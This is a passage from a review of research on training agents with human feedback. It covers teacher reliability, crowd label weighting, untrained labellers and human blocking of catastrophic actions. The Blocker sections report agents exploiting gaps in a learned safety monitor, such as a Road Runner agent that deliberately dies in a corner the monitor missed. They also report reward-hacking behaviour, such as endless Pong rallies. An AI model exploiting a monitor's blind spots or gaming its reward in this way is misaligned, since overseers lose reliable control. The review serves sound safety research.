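Other mistakes are nearly harmless. Li and colleagues also used a vision-language model, a program that interprets images and text, to judge an agent balancing a pole by comparing pairs of images. The smallest model got 46% of pairs wrong, yet the agent reached a return of −201, against −2,237 when the same share of errors fell at random. Most of the model's errors were on almost identical images, where a wrong choice gives little information about how to balance well. In a single run with a larger model that made 7% errors, the agent did worse than with random errors, reaching −158 against −22. Error rate alone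 is therefore a poor predictor of how well someone will teach.

### Asking the teacher who knows

If reliability varies between situations, an obvious remedy is to send each question to the person best able to answer it. Daniels-Koch and Freedman tested this in *The Expertise Problem*, using PEBBLE and four simulated teachers. Each teacher's β followed a bell curve that peaked at 1 in one region of the task. With the coffee robot, for example, one teacher might be reliable at the counter and another in the doorway. No teacher would specialise in comparing a clip at the counter with a clip at the table.

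The agents had to balance a pole on a cart (cartpole) or walk on two legs (walker). For each question, the program chose either a random teacher or the one with the highest β for that pair. The study also varied how the program picked the pairs. It could favour pairs on which several reward models disagreed, pairs of similar clips (which are more likely to lie within one teacher's region), or a mixture of the two.

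| Teacher | Pairs chosen for | Cartpole | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Disagreement | 396 ± 338 | 259 ± 186 |
| Most reliable | Disagreement | 756 ± 334 | 890 ± 95 |
| Most reliable | Similarity | 580 ± 262 | 950 ± 21 |
| Most reliable | Both | 794 ± 196 | 939 ± 71 |

The figures are mean final rewards, with standard deviations over five runs. On walker, choosing the right teacher made a difference of 631 points, nearly seven times its standard error (the likely size of a chance difference between two such averages). On cartpole, the gain of 360 points is only about 1.7 standard errors, so it could be due to chance. Asking about similar clips also seems to have hurt performance on cartpole, and Daniels-Koch and Freedman suspect that the questions became too uninformative.

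The researchers gave the selector each teacher's β for every pair, information that no real system has. They also set the width of the bell curves so that, for any clip, some teacher was reliable enough to train a good agent. The experiment therefore measures how much a system loses by ignoring expertise that is present in the group and known exactly. It doesn't cover a group in which nobody can judge the dangerous moments. Daniels-Koch and Freedman report that their first attempts to infer expertise from the teachers' answers suggested that this would be difficult.

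### Working out whom to trust

Other researchers have made progress on an easier version of the problem, in which each teacher's accuracy stays constant. In *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills* (Yamagata, McConville and Santos-Rodríguez, 2021), simulated trainers labelled an agent's actions right or wrong while the agent also learned from a programmed reward. The method estimates the probability that a given trainer's label is correct.

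Suppose the coffee robot can pass the sofa on the left or the right, and its own experience of the reward gives the left route an 80% chance of being better. A trainer has approved the left route three times, objected to it once, and said nothing about the right. The update then runs as follows:

1. The robot starts at C = 0.5, which treats the trainer's verdicts as coin tosses. Her net vote for the left route is 3 − 1 = 2.
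2. It weighs the two possibilities. "Left is better" gets 0.8 × C² = 0.2, and "right is better" gets 0.2 × (1 − C)² = 0.05. The left route therefore keeps its 80% chance.
3. It estimates how often the trainer was correct. She was correct three times out of four if left is better, and once if it isn't, so the new C is (0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 1)/4 = 0.65.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 with the new C. The left route's chance rises to 93% and C to 0.72, and after a few more rounds C settles at about 0.73.
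5. It moves the trainer's overall C, an average across situations, part of the way towards 0.73. The move is larger where the trainer has given more verdicts.
6. It combines her votes with its own experience. If her overall C is 0.73, the robot now takes the left route about 97% of the time.

If the trainer had approved once and objected three times, C would have settled at about 0.27, and the robot would have treated her objections as recommendations. A trainer who is reliably wrong is therefore as useful as one who is reliably right. Yamagata and colleagues confirmed this in a small version of Pac-Man, where trainers with accuracies of 0.2 and 0.8 helped about equally. With eight trainers whose accuracies ranged from 0.2 to 0.9, the agent's estimates of those accuracies converged to the true values, and it learned faster than an agent that assumed 0.8 for everyone.

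The programmed reward makes this possible. If the robot's own experience had given each route a 50% chance, step 3 would have returned exactly 0.5, and the estimate would never have moved. An agent that depends entirely on its teachers has no independent evidence. A single C per trainer would also miss someone who is unreliable only in certain situations, such as near children. Yamagata and colleagues leave separate estimates for different situations to future work.

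Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2025), in *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning*, added a way to choose the questions. After each attempt, the agent asks only about the actions whose merit is most uncertain. With four trainers of accuracy 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, this worked better in Pac-Man than asking about random actions, but made almost no difference in a taxi game. In a game about crossing a frozen lake, the benefit was largest on the map with the fewest safe routes. They suggest that where many routes work, uncertainty often means that several actions are equally good. They also found that when a trainer's accuracy is already known, using it works better than estimating it.

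Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, estimate reliability without any reward. Their method is for supervised fine-tuning, in which a language model learns to reproduce people's labels directly. It involves no reward model and no trial and error, so it isn't RLHF, but it has to solve the same problem of whom to believe. It treats each label as a mixture of the model's own prediction and a random guess. If the model gives a label probability p, there are K possible labels, and the annotator has expertise w between 0 and 1, then

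P(annotator gives this label) = w × p + (1 − w)/K.

Suppose an annotator picks one of four options, and the model gives that option only a 10% chance. If w = 0.9, the formula attributes 0.09 to knowledge and 0.025 to guessing, so the label has 78% of its normal effect on the model. If w = 0.1, the two parts are 0.01 and 0.225, and the effect drops to 4%. Training also lowers w a little in both cases, because the model gives the label a lower probability than the 25% it would have under blind guessing.

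REALM reached 92.4% accuracy using one label per comment from real crowd workers, who had marked personal attacks in Wikipedia comments. Ordinary training reached 84.7%, and training on correct labels reached 96.3%. Ghiasvand and colleagues had deliberately combined the 150 workers who agreed most with the reference answers and the 150 who agreed least. When they used emotion labels from trained raters of similar quality, REALM barely improved on ordinary training.

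REALM can work even when most annotators are usually wrong. In one simulation with two-choice questions about everyday physics, one annotator was right 90% of the time and the other two were each right 10% of the time, so 63% of the labels were wrong. The largest model scored 26% after ordinary training and 76% with REALM, probably because it had learned enough beforehand to identify the reliable annotator. The model also had to identify that annotator quickly. When a smaller model's estimates of annotator expertise adapted five times more slowly, its accuracy fell from 66% to 42%, because it had already learned the wrong answers.

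Agreement among annotators is a much weaker basis for trust. Ghiasvand and colleagues also tested Dawid and Skene's 1979 method, which infers each annotator's accuracy from everyone's labels before training starts. On a set of four-choice science questions with the same mix of annotators, it led to 19% accuracy, compared with 45% for a model trained on all the labels unchanged. The two poor annotators had pulled the method's estimates towards the wrong consensus. To identify a good teacher among poor ones, a system seems to need some evidence besides their labels, such as a programmed reward or prior knowledge of the subject.

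### Whether the best performer teaches best

The experiments so far have defined expertise as judging accurately. In *Improving interactive reinforcement learning*, Cruz, Magg and colleagues (2019) asked whether agents that are skilled at a task make good teachers. They trained 100 agents in simulation to wipe a table, moving a cup out of the way as they went. The agents could finish by a shorter or a longer route. Some specialized in one route, while others, which Cruz and colleagues call polymaths, explored both about equally.

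The researchers then used individual agents as teachers, which told new learners what to do in about a quarter of situations. The specialist in the short route had earned the most reward, averaging 0.11 per attempt against about zero for the polymath. But its learners did only slightly better than learners with no teacher, while the polymath's learned faster and ended with more reward. The specialist had never visited some of the situations that beginners got into, so it had no useful advice for them. The comparison involves only one teacher of each kind, so it shows that the best performer can be the worse teacher, but not how often that happens.

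Cruz and colleagues also varied how often the advice was correct. When 75% of it was correct, learners did no better than without advice, and giving advice more often made them slightly worse. At 80% there was still little benefit, but at 95% learners did about as well as with perfect advice. Ignoring most of the advice helped learners when the advice was poor and hurt them when it was good.

These thresholds are much stricter than any in the theory of comparisons, where an agent can still learn, though slowly, from a teacher who is right 75% of the time. In the table-wiping task, the learner follows advice immediately, and a wrong move often ends the attempt with a penalty. A mistaken comparison only adds one bad label, which later labels can outweigh. A teacher who directs an agent's actions may therefore need to be considerably more accurate than one who compares clips afterwards.

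### Errors nobody programmed

We cannot learn from these experiments how often people make the programmed errors, or what other errors people make. The *B-Pref* teachers all start from the true reward, so none of them misunderstands the task or changes its standard for a good delivery. They also never get tired. In most of the crowd experiments, each teacher makes separate mistakes, but according to the theory, the errors that teachers share are the hardest to correct. Even in REALM's test of systematic errors, each annotator's wrong answers followed a separate fixed pattern. The method's average advantage over ordinary training still shrank, because the patterns made it harder to identify the reliable annotators.

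Programmed errors have nonetheless become a standard substitute for human ones. In *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) propose grouping users with similar tastes so that each group can share a robot policy. To make their 30 simulated users more realistic, they altered 16% or 28% of the labels, choosing one of the five *B-Pref* error types at random each time. They leave tests with real users and physical robots to future work. Some researchers have checked programmed labels against human ones. *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* (Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues, 2024), for example, compares the two on three movement tasks, using labels from a human crowd. As another check, Daniels-Koch and Freedman suggest creating human specialists by training people to judge different tasks or by limiting what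 each of them can see.

Most of these studies also measure reward and say little about safety. A walking robot that ends with a return of 890 may have fallen thousands of times on the way, and a good average can hide a rare disaster. Erskine and colleagues come closest to measuring harm during training. They used a simulator of type 1 diabetes that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts in place of some preclinical trials. The agent chose insulin doses, and the researchers recorded how much of the training period each virtual patient's blood sugar spent in the healthy range:

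| Virtual patient | No feedback | Feedback on random actions | Feedback on uncertain actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child | 36.7% | 49.5% | 54.4% |
| Adolescent | 45.7% | 69.6% | 75.6% |
| Adult | 60.6% | 80.4% | 88.6% |

Feedback from a mixed group of trainers, one of whom was wrong 70% of the time, made learning considerably safer by this measure. The agent also had a programmed reward, and the child's blood sugar was still out of range for almost half of the training period. Time in range also counts a slightly high reading the same as a dangerously low one, so the figures do not show how often a real patient would have been seriously harmed.

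## Experiments in which untrained people judge an agent's behaviour

Real teachers have habits that nobody programmed into the simulated ones. Researchers first noticed this with live ratings, where a person praises or criticises an agent as it acts. TAMER, an early system, worked this way. Christiano and colleagues point out that TAMER's tasks were much simpler than their own, so an agent could learn them fairly quickly.

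### Praise and blame

Cederborg, Grover and colleagues summarise the findings of early studies in *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*. People praise more than they criticise, and they stop praising once the agent seems to have learned the task. They also use the praise button to encourage the agent, or to comment on what they think it will do next. When researchers added a separate button for encouragement, people's use of the rating button matched the algorithm's assumptions more closely, and the agent learned better.

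An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm treats praise as reward to collect, but people don't seem to mean it that way. Chuang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Using Machine Teaching to Investigate Human Assumptions when Teaching Reinforcement Learners*, measured how much this matters. They recruited 791 people online to train cartoon dogs to walk home along a row of four tiles with a door at one end. After every step, the person gave the dog a rating between −1 and 1. Each dog started next to the door, so the teacher had to drive it away from home before teaching it the way back from the far tiles. A dog that had not learned the whole route after 40 steps counted as a failure.

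Most of the dogs learned by the same rule but differed in γ, the weight they gave to later rewards:

new value of a step = 0.1 × old value + 0.9 × (rating + γ × best value available from the next tile).

Suppose a step has a value of 0, and the teacher gives it feedback of −0.5. The best step from the next tile has a value of 0.9. With γ = 0, the value of the first step falls to −0.45, as the teacher intended. With γ = 0.9, it rises to 0.28, so the dog becomes more likely to repeat the step the teacher criticised.

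People successfully trained about half of the dogs with γ = 0, but less than a quarter of those with γ = 0.9. An ideal teacher could have trained either type in 11 steps on average, whereas people took 21 to 25 steps when they succeeded. Some participants saw a preview of how each possible rating would change the dog's preferences, which saved them a little time but made no detectable difference to their success rate. In this task, changing the learner helped much more than showing the teacher how it worked.

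Policy shaping, the approach that Yamagata and colleagues later extended, treats a rating as a verdict on one action. Cederborg and colleagues tested it with 26 campus volunteers, who played Pac-Man for five minutes and then marked actions in recorded games as correct or bad. The agent assumed that each mark had a 70% chance of being right and combined the marks with what it learned from the game's own score. These are its average scores over 1,000 games of learning:

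| Teacher | First board | Second board |
|---|---|---|
| None | 426 | 354 |
| Simulated | 444 | 372 |
| Volunteers, free to interpret silence | 462 | 413 |
| Volunteers told that silence means approval | 447 | 371 |
| Volunteers told that silence means criticism | 459 | 410 |

The volunteers outperformed the simulated teacher because it accepted only one way to win and marked other good moves as bad. A simulated teacher's results are therefore not always an upper limit on what people can achieve. But the agent would have learned to win on these boards anyway, so the volunteers could only affect how quickly it learned.

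Telling the volunteers that the agent would take silence as approval removed nearly all of their advantage over the simulated teacher. The volunteers gave no rating about 30% of the time, and the agent learned best when it took silence as approval, even from people who had been told the opposite. This may not show that people meant their silence as approval, because the recorded games were better than random play, and so marking every action as good also worked better than marking every action as bad.

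### Contractors and short clips

Christiano and colleagues hired contractors to compare short recordings of an agent, so that nobody had to watch it continuously, as live rating requires. The contractors were given one or two sentences about each task. For Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, they were told to prefer whichever robot was standing upright and to break ties by speed to the right. For Atari video games, the contractors played the game for five minutes before judging, and the instructions listed good and bad events, such as hitting an enemy ship or losing one's own. Comparisons took three to five seconds on average, and each task took between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time.

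The agents had no other information about their goals. The researchers hid the on-screen score and removed the signals that normally indicate that an agent has died or fallen over. They also dropped the usual penalty for large torques, the turning forces in a robot's joints, because people can't see them in a video. This made the test fairer to the contractors, but it left untested whether they could teach a robot to avoid something invisible, such as straining its motors.

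On eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained on 700 human comparisons nearly matched agents trained on the true reward, although their learning was less stable. Other agents learned from a synthetic teacher that always chose the clip with the higher true reward. Human labels were between half as efficient and equally efficient, depending on the task, except on Ant, where they were clearly better, apparently because the contractors were told to prefer upright robots. The programmed reward included a similar bonus, but it helped less. Whoever wrote the instructions deserves some of the credit for this result, because the contractors needed to recognise an upright robot but did not need to know that standing upright was a good thing to teach first.

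The seven Atari games were harder, even with 5,500 comparisons per game. Perfect labels brought the agent close to normal reinforcement learning on BeamRider and Pong, but not on Space Invaders or Breakout. Human labels worked about as well as perfect labels or slightly worse on most games, and often gave about the same results as 40% fewer perfect labels. On Qbert, the agent trained by contractors never got past the first level. Christiano and colleagues suggest this is because short clips of the game are confusing. On Enduro, a racing game, the agent trained by contractors did better than the one trained on the game's own score. An agent that drives at random rarely overtakes anyone, so it rarely scores, but the contractors rewarded any progress towards overtaking.

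The rule from the theory section gives a rough estimate of the error rates that could explain these losses. Labels would be half as efficient as perfect ones if about 15% were randomly reversed, and 60% as efficient if about 11% were. The contractors' true error rate may have been lower, because Christiano and colleagues also attribute the losses to disagreements between contractors and uneven timing. When many labels arrived at once, they covered only a narrow range of the agent's behaviour.

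The reward model made its own allowance for mistakes. It assumed that contractors answered at random 10% of the time, however obvious the better clip was. Since a random answer is right half the time, this is equivalent to reversing 5% of labels:

P(1 preferred to 2) = 0.9 × (probability from the logistic formula) + 0.05.

The model therefore gives every choice at least a 5% chance, so one slip adds at most 3.0 to its loss. Under the plain formula, a slip on a pair to which the model assigned odds of a thousand to one would add 6.9, and training would distort the rewards to fit it. The 10% was assumed rather than measured from how often the contractors slipped.

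Both the timing and the accuracy of the labels mattered. When the researchers collected every label at the start, the reward model captured only part of the true goal. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of moves. This can happen even if every label is correct, so an untrained teacher has to be available at intervals throughout training.

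Christiano and colleagues also taught three behaviours that had no programmed reward. A one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, another robot learned to run on one leg from 800, and an Enduro car learned to keep level with the traffic from about 1,300. These tasks best demonstrate the purpose of RLHF, but the researchers gave the feedback themselves. The experiments are therefore good evidence that contractors can teach tasks with a known score, but much weaker evidence for tasks without one.

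### Using people only to guide exploration

In RLHF, a repeated mistake becomes part of the goal. Torne, Balsells and colleagues (2023), in *Breadcrumbs to the Goal*, designed a method called Human Guided Exploration to prevent this. People influence where the robot practises, while a separate learner works out how to get from place to place. With the coffee robot, it would work like this:

1. The designers specify the goal, a full cup on the table.
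2. A person sees two situations that the robot has already reached and picks the one closer to the goal.
3. A neural network learns from these choices to estimate how far each situation is from the goal.
4. The robot chooses an earlier situation to return to, usually one that seems close to the goal. It goes back there and then moves at random to see what else it can reach.
5. The learner treats every recorded trip as a correct demonstration of how to reach the place where it ended. A trip that ended at the sofa is a failed delivery but a perfectly good lesson in reaching the sofa.

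Human judgements affect step 4 but not step 5. The robot returns to a place with a probability proportional to exp(−α × estimated distance), where α sets how strongly the estimates affect the choice. With α = 1 and three places at estimated distances of 1, 2 and 4, the robot returns to the nearest 71% of the time and to the farthest 3.5% of the time. If people mistakenly swap those two, the robot will start from the most promising place 3.5% of the time instead of 71%. This makes learning much slower, but once a trip from there reaches the table, the robot learns the route correctly. In ordinary RLHF, the same mistake would have given the wrong place the highest reward, and the robot might have learned to stay there.

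Torne and colleagues tested the method with 109 volunteers in 13 countries, aged 18 to over 65. A simulated robot arm had to open a sliding cabinet, a microwave and a hinged cabinet in that order. The volunteers saw a video of a successful attempt and were asked for about 30 comparisons each, which took less than two minutes on average. Their 2,678 labels trained the robot better than labels from a program, perhaps because the program's simple reward carried less information than their judgements. The volunteers' labels also trained it better than 1,670 labels from four people. Torne and colleagues conclude that more varied teachers did no harm, but the larger group also supplied 60% more labels, so the comparison can't show that variety helped.

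The volunteers were acquaintances of the research team, and about three-quarters had a college or graduate degree. They were non-experts in the sense that the team did not select them for skill in robotics. The question was easy for a layperson, since most people can see whether a microwave door is open.

Torne and colleagues then trained a physical robot arm, starting from five imperfect demonstrations per task. It learned to pick up and place objects with about 130 labels from one person, and to draw the letter U with 150. At the crowd's pace of roughly four seconds per label, 130 labels would take about nine minutes, but the robot needed 20 to 30 hours of practice for the first task and 6 hours for the second. In simulations with synthetic labels, asking for feedback more often reduced the practice needed but increased the number of labels.

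*Autonomous Robotic Reinforcement Learning with Asynchronous Human Feedback* (2023) extends this approach to robots that have nobody to put the objects back after each attempt. The robot alternates between working towards the goal and back to the starting position, and untrained people on the internet supply occasional comparisons for both.

To get this protection against mistakes, designers must describe the goal as a situation to reach, so people can't use this feedback to say that the robot should carry the cup smoothly or keep it away from a toddler. The claim that mistakes only slow learning rests partly on tests with synthetic noise, and it assumes that the robot can keep practising. In the drawing task, every wrong stroke left a mark that spoiled the rest of the attempt, so Torne and colleagues had to limit the random exploration and expand it slowly.

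### Human and scripted labels side by side

Many newer methods have had little or no testing with people. In *Leveraging Sub-optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Muslimani and Taylor (2024) argue that such testing is essential. They cite a finding by Metcalf and colleagues that the relative performance of algorithms can differ between human and simulated teachers. Muslimani and Taylor's method gives random behaviour the lowest possible reward before anyone judges the agent, so that people don't waste answers on it. They report that it also worked in a study with 16 people.

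Luu, Kim and colleagues (2026) reduced the number of human labels much further in *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*. In their standard set-up, a person or a script compares only ten pairs of clips. A program trained on videos of human activity then finds similar pairs among thousands of unlabelled ones and infers labels for them. The agent learns from stored recordings without acting in its environment, so it can't cause new harm during this stage.

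Across seven data sets, agents averaged 75.5 with human labels and 78.6 with scripted ones. The averages hide a large difference between tasks. People outside robotics labelled only the four robot-arm tasks, while the other human labels came from an existing data set. Luu and colleagues also report what happens when every reward is zero, which shows how much of the score comes from the recordings alone:

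| Task | Zero reward | Scripted labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm, average of four tasks | 51.4 | 67.6 | 67.2 |
| Hopping robot, recordings partly from an expert agent | 53.6 | 105.7 | 109.3 |
| Walking robot, recordings from a partly trained agent | 19.4 | 66.3 | 59.4 |
| Walking robot, recordings partly from an expert agent | 100.7 | 108.1 | 90.8 |

The arm scores are percentages of successful attempts, and the others are points on a scale where 100 is roughly expert level. On the arm tasks, four people with no robotics background improved the agents by about 16 points, as much as the script did. Most of the overall gap between people and scripts comes from the last row, where agents with human labels scored even lower than agents with no reward. Scores in that row varied by about 7 points between runs for both, so this could be partly chance. On another hopping data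 set, scripted labels were ineffective even in large numbers, and Luu and colleagues used human labels in their main results instead.

The near tie on the arm tasks is encouraging, but ten comparisons are too few to show what happens when people occasionally judge wrongly. A person who is wrong 10% of the time will get all ten right about a third of the time. If that person makes a mistake, the program may copy it to many similar pairs, turning a random error into a systematic one.

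### When people prefer the lower score

Scripted labels are a reliable standard only if the script is right. *Residual Reward Models* (Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues, 2025) reports a case where people disagreed with the script. Five volunteers taught a simulated robot arm to open a window, with a budget of 400 comparisons. The robot already had a programmed reward for moving its hand towards the handle, and the volunteers' labels trained a correction to that reward. It learned faster and succeeded more often than a robot trained on human labels alone.

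The screen showed each clip's total score under the full programmed reward, which volunteers could consult when a choice was difficult. In some comparisons, most volunteers still preferred the clip with the lower score. Cao and colleagues explain that a high-scoring movement can look clumsy or indirect. They don't say how often most volunteers preferred the lower-scoring clip.

Measuring accuracy by agreement with the programmed reward would count these choices as errors, which seems too harsh. The volunteers could see the scores, so they were probably not just overlooking something. Engineers wrote the reward to help a robot open a window. It is based on how close the hand is to the handle and how far the window has moved, with no term for smooth or direct movement. Someone who cares about smoothness disagrees with that formula but may still share the goal of opening the window.

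The volunteers could still have been bad teachers of window-opening. Each clip covers only a tenth of an attempt, and a clumsy push may move the window further than a graceful approach. If most people favour grace, more labels will strengthen that preference, and the agent may learn to move gracefully but open the window less often. To test this, researchers would need to train otherwise identical agents on human and scripted labels, record how often each opens the window, and ask other people to judge the finished movements. Cao and colleagues did not train an agent on scripted labels for this task.

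In the Atari game Enduro, contractors rewarded progress that the game ignored, and the agent ended up with a higher game score. In Qbert, another Atari game, human labels led to a lower score than perfect labels did. A teacher's disagreement with a programmed reward is therefore a poor measure of the teacher's mistakes unless someone also checks what the agent learned. When people want something that no score measures, such as an elegant backflip, the only check is to ask people again.

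### Time, expertise and harm

These studies make a strong case that untrained people can teach simple, visible goals with little effort. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 Atari labels took about five hours and would cost $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for the computing. Since then, researchers have reduced the human time for some tasks to minutes. Much of that saving comes from giving the agent other information, which also limits the damage a teacher can do:

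| Study | Teachers | Other guidance for the agent | Standard of comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cederborg and colleagues | 26 campus volunteers | The game's score | A simulated teacher with one winning strategy |
| Chuang and colleagues | 749 online workers, after exclusions | None | A computed ideal teacher |
| Christiano and colleagues | Paid contractors | None | True reward and perfect labels |
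| Torne and colleagues, kitchen task | 109 acquaintances of the team | A specified goal | Synthetic labels |
| Luu and colleagues, arm tasks | Four people outside robotics | Recorded behaviour | Scripted labels |
| Cao and colleagues | Five volunteers | Part of a programmed reward | An agent without that reward |

None of these comparisons uses a human expert. When contractors' labels are half as efficient as perfect ones, part of the shortfall comes from mistakes that a robotics engineer would also have made with the same two-second clips. An engineer might be no better at seeing which robot is upright, but might be much better at seeing which one is about to fall. The studies' designers also did some of the difficult thinking when they chose the clips, wrote the instructions and decided what counted as better.

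The main results also don't include counts of harmful acts. Christiano and colleagues told contractors that a clip showing the agent's death was definitely bad, but the contractors saw the clip only after the agent had died. This did no harm because the agent was simulated. Torne and colleagues used physical robots, which moved at random as part of their training while a person checked on them only occasionally. The results cover how many goals the robots reached and how well they drew, but not how often they hit something.

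## Experiments on preventing harm while the agent learns

Comparison feedback reaches an agent only after it has acted. If the coffee robot swings a hot cup into a child, even a perfect teacher's feedback comes too late to prevent that accident and can only make another one less likely.

People have to step in earlier to prevent the first accident. They can block a dangerous action before it takes effect, let the agent make its mistakes in a simulator built from human data, or take over the controls.

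### What late feedback can still do

Feedback on recordings can still make the finished policy safer. Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, give the agent two separate signals. One is a programmed reward for doing the task. The other is a safety cost, which the agent has to keep below a fixed limit and which a program learns from labels:

1. The agent makes a round of attempts, and the program picks out those that contain unfamiliar situations.
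2. An evaluator watches each of these attempts and marks every segment in which anything unsafe happened.
3. Each moment inherits the label of its segment, and a classifier learns how often each situation occurs in safe and unsafe segments.
4. The program charges a cost for any situation that the classifier thinks is more likely unsafe than safe.
5. The agent trains on the reward and the cost, and the next round begins.

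If the robot walks past the sofa and then spills the coffee, the harmless walk gets an "unsafe" label too. Other segments in which the robot passes the sofa safely will usually correct this. The reverse mistake can't happen with a careful evaluator, who would never label a segment with a spill "safe". Chirra and colleagues prove that, with enough feedback, an agent that keeps the learned cost within the limit also keeps the true cost within it.

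The proof assumes that the evaluator notices every hazard. If she misses the toddler at the edge of the picture 40% of the time, she still labels 60% of those segments "unsafe", so the classifier assigns them a cost. If she misses the toddler 60% of the time, the classifier assigns no cost, and more labels only reinforce the mistake.

Chirra and colleagues report violation rates below 2% on seven benchmark tasks with strict safety limits. Two other methods that had to infer the cost each exceeded 10% on at least three of the tasks. The evaluator can be a person or a program that computes the true cost, so these figures are evidence about the algorithm but little evidence about how well people spot hazards.

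### Blocking the action

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, put a person between the agent's decision and its effect. They wanted an agent to learn three Atari games without a single catastrophe, which they defined as something the overseer considers unacceptable even at the start of training. A learner driver may drive too slowly, for example, but must never hit a pedestrian. Their method works as follows:

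1. The game runs slowly, and a person sees each action that the agent proposes.
2. If the action would cause a catastrophe, the person blocks it. The game receives a safe action instead, and the agent receives a penalty.
3. The computer stores every situation, every proposed action and the person's decision.
4. After 4.5 hours, a neural network called the Blocker learns to imitate those decisions.
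5. The Blocker replaces the person, and the agent trains for another 12 to 24 hours at full speed.

Atari games contain no real catastrophes, so the researchers chose events to treat as catastrophes. In Pong, the agent's paddle must not go near the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders, the agent must not shoot its own defensive barriers, and in Road Runner it must not lose a life on the first level. Agents without oversight broke each of these rules more than 10,000 times. With blocking, the agents in Pong and Space Invaders learned to play well and never broke their rules. In Road Runner, deaths fell from one in 200 frames to one in 10,000.

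Two of the authors served as overseers, but the task didn't require their expertise. Saunders and colleagues chose only catastrophes that a player can avoid at the last moment, so the overseer had to recognise the danger and know one action that averts it. They ruled out losing a point in Pong because the decisive mistake often comes hundreds of frames earlier. A kitchen robot can pose both kinds of hazard. Anyone can stop its arm just before it hits a toddler, but if it starts down a staircase with a tray that is too heavy for it, there may be no safe action left by the time an untrained person notices anything wrong.

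Blocking also prevented catastrophes that a penalty alone did not. The researchers trained other agents with a large penalty for each catastrophe but did not block them. These agents caused far fewer catastrophes than agents with no oversight, but never stopped completely. In Pong, the cause seems to have been forgetting. An agent that stays away from the bottom of the screen gets no new experience of it, and later training gradually overwrites what the agent learned there. Even after an agent had mastered the game, the probability it assigned to a forbidden move varied between one in a billion and 30%.

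The Blocker has to stay in place for as long as the agent keeps learning. In Pong, the protected agent caused no catastrophes, but it still attempted about one in every 80 games, and without the Blocker those attempts would have succeeded. The attempts stopped only when the researchers switched off learning and made the agent always take the action it rated highest.

### Why zero accidents requires so few misses

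Suppose an agent attempts N catastrophic actions, and the Blocker misses each one with probability m, independently of the others. Then

chance of no accidents = (1 − m)ᴺ ≈ exp(−mN).

If an agent attempts N = 10,000 harmful actions, roughly the fewest that an agent without oversight took, a Blocker that catches 99% of them will let about 100 through. A Blocker that misses one in 10,000 on average has a 37% chance of catching them all. To have a 95% chance, it can miss no more than about one in 195,000.

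A few hours of data can't confirm such a low miss rate. The Pong Blocker learned from 120 examples of catastrophes. Even if it had caught all of 120 new ones, its true miss rate could still have been as high as 2.5%, at the 95% confidence level. Confirming a rate of one in 195,000 would take nearly 600,000 test cases without a miss.

By the same calculation, a human overseer who catches 99% of attempts has only a 30% chance of getting through 120 of them without an accident.

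The task in Pong was easier than this suggests for two reasons. The penalty taught the agent to attempt fewer catastrophes, which lowered N. The rule also depended only on the paddle's height, so a network could learn it almost exactly. The same Blocker stopped every attempt by the other agents Saunders and colleagues tested, including one they had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone.

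The formula doesn't cover the failure in Road Runner, because the Blocker's misses weren't independent. A learner that gains from accidents will keep returning to any situation where its protection fails, and an agent in this game can score more by dying at the right moment and repeating the first level than by moving on to the second. An early version of the Blocker kept deaths rare for most of 16 million frames. The agent then learned to run along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the Coyote to kill it. The Blocker had not learned to recognise this strategy, and the death rate rose almost to that of an agent without oversight.

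Some of the deaths came from mistakes in the overseers' own labels. After Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the 20,000 frames of training data and retrained the Blocker, the average death rate fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame. The researchers who made these mistakes had designed the task themselves, and the hazard takes no skill to see.

The Blocker estimates how likely an action is to be catastrophic and blocks any action above a threshold, so designers can reduce misses by lowering the threshold. Saunders and colleagues recommend starting with a very low threshold, which also blocks many harmless actions, and raising it only until the agent can learn. A very low threshold might stop a kitchen robot from moving whenever anyone is in the room.

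### How long a person would have to watch

Saunders and colleagues also estimated the human labour:

time = seconds per decision × frames per catastrophe × catastrophes needed.

In Pong, the person took 0.8 seconds per frame, the agent attempted a catastrophe about once in 166 frames, and the Blocker needed 120 examples. Multiplying these figures gives about 16,000 seconds, or 4.4 hours, of the person's time.

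The middle term grows as the agent improves. After 200,000 frames, the Pong agent attempted a catastrophe only about once in 100,000 frames. If the person had started with an agent that attempted catastrophes this rarely, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 110 days of continuous watching. Hazards that appear late in a task also increase the human time needed. In Montezuma's Revenge, an agent may need 100 million frames to reach every room with a ledge it could fall from. Saunders and colleagues estimate that this would take a year or more of human time. At 0.8 seconds per frame, it would take about two and a half years.

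One proposal is to let the overseer rest while the agent is far from danger. But a program would then have to decide when to call the person back, and it would need the same tiny miss rate as the Blocker. Another is to have agents seek out catastrophes early in training, while the person is still watching. This would shorten the person's work but give them many more chances to miss a catastrophe.

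### Making the mistakes in a simulator

An agent can have accidents in a simulator without doing real harm, but many real tasks have no good simulator. In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) therefore trained a neural network to act as a simulator, using recordings of people. They used a method called ReQueST, which earlier researchers had tested only in simple two-dimensional settings with programmed feedback. The agent's task was to collect three apples in a 3D arena, one of them behind a gate, without falling off the edge.

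1. Contractors explore the arena using a keyboard, with instructions to look around thoroughly and avoid the edge.
2. A network learns to predict the next video frames from the previous frames and the actions. It now works as a simulator.
3. The simulator generates clips of random behaviour, including falls that never happened in the real arena.
4. A contractor watches each clip and draws a curve showing how good each moment is, from −1 to 1. A reward model learns from these sketches.
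5. The computer searches for imaginary behaviour that the reward model rates very highly or very poorly, and a contractor sketches rewards for that too. This exposes cases in which the reward model is badly wrong.
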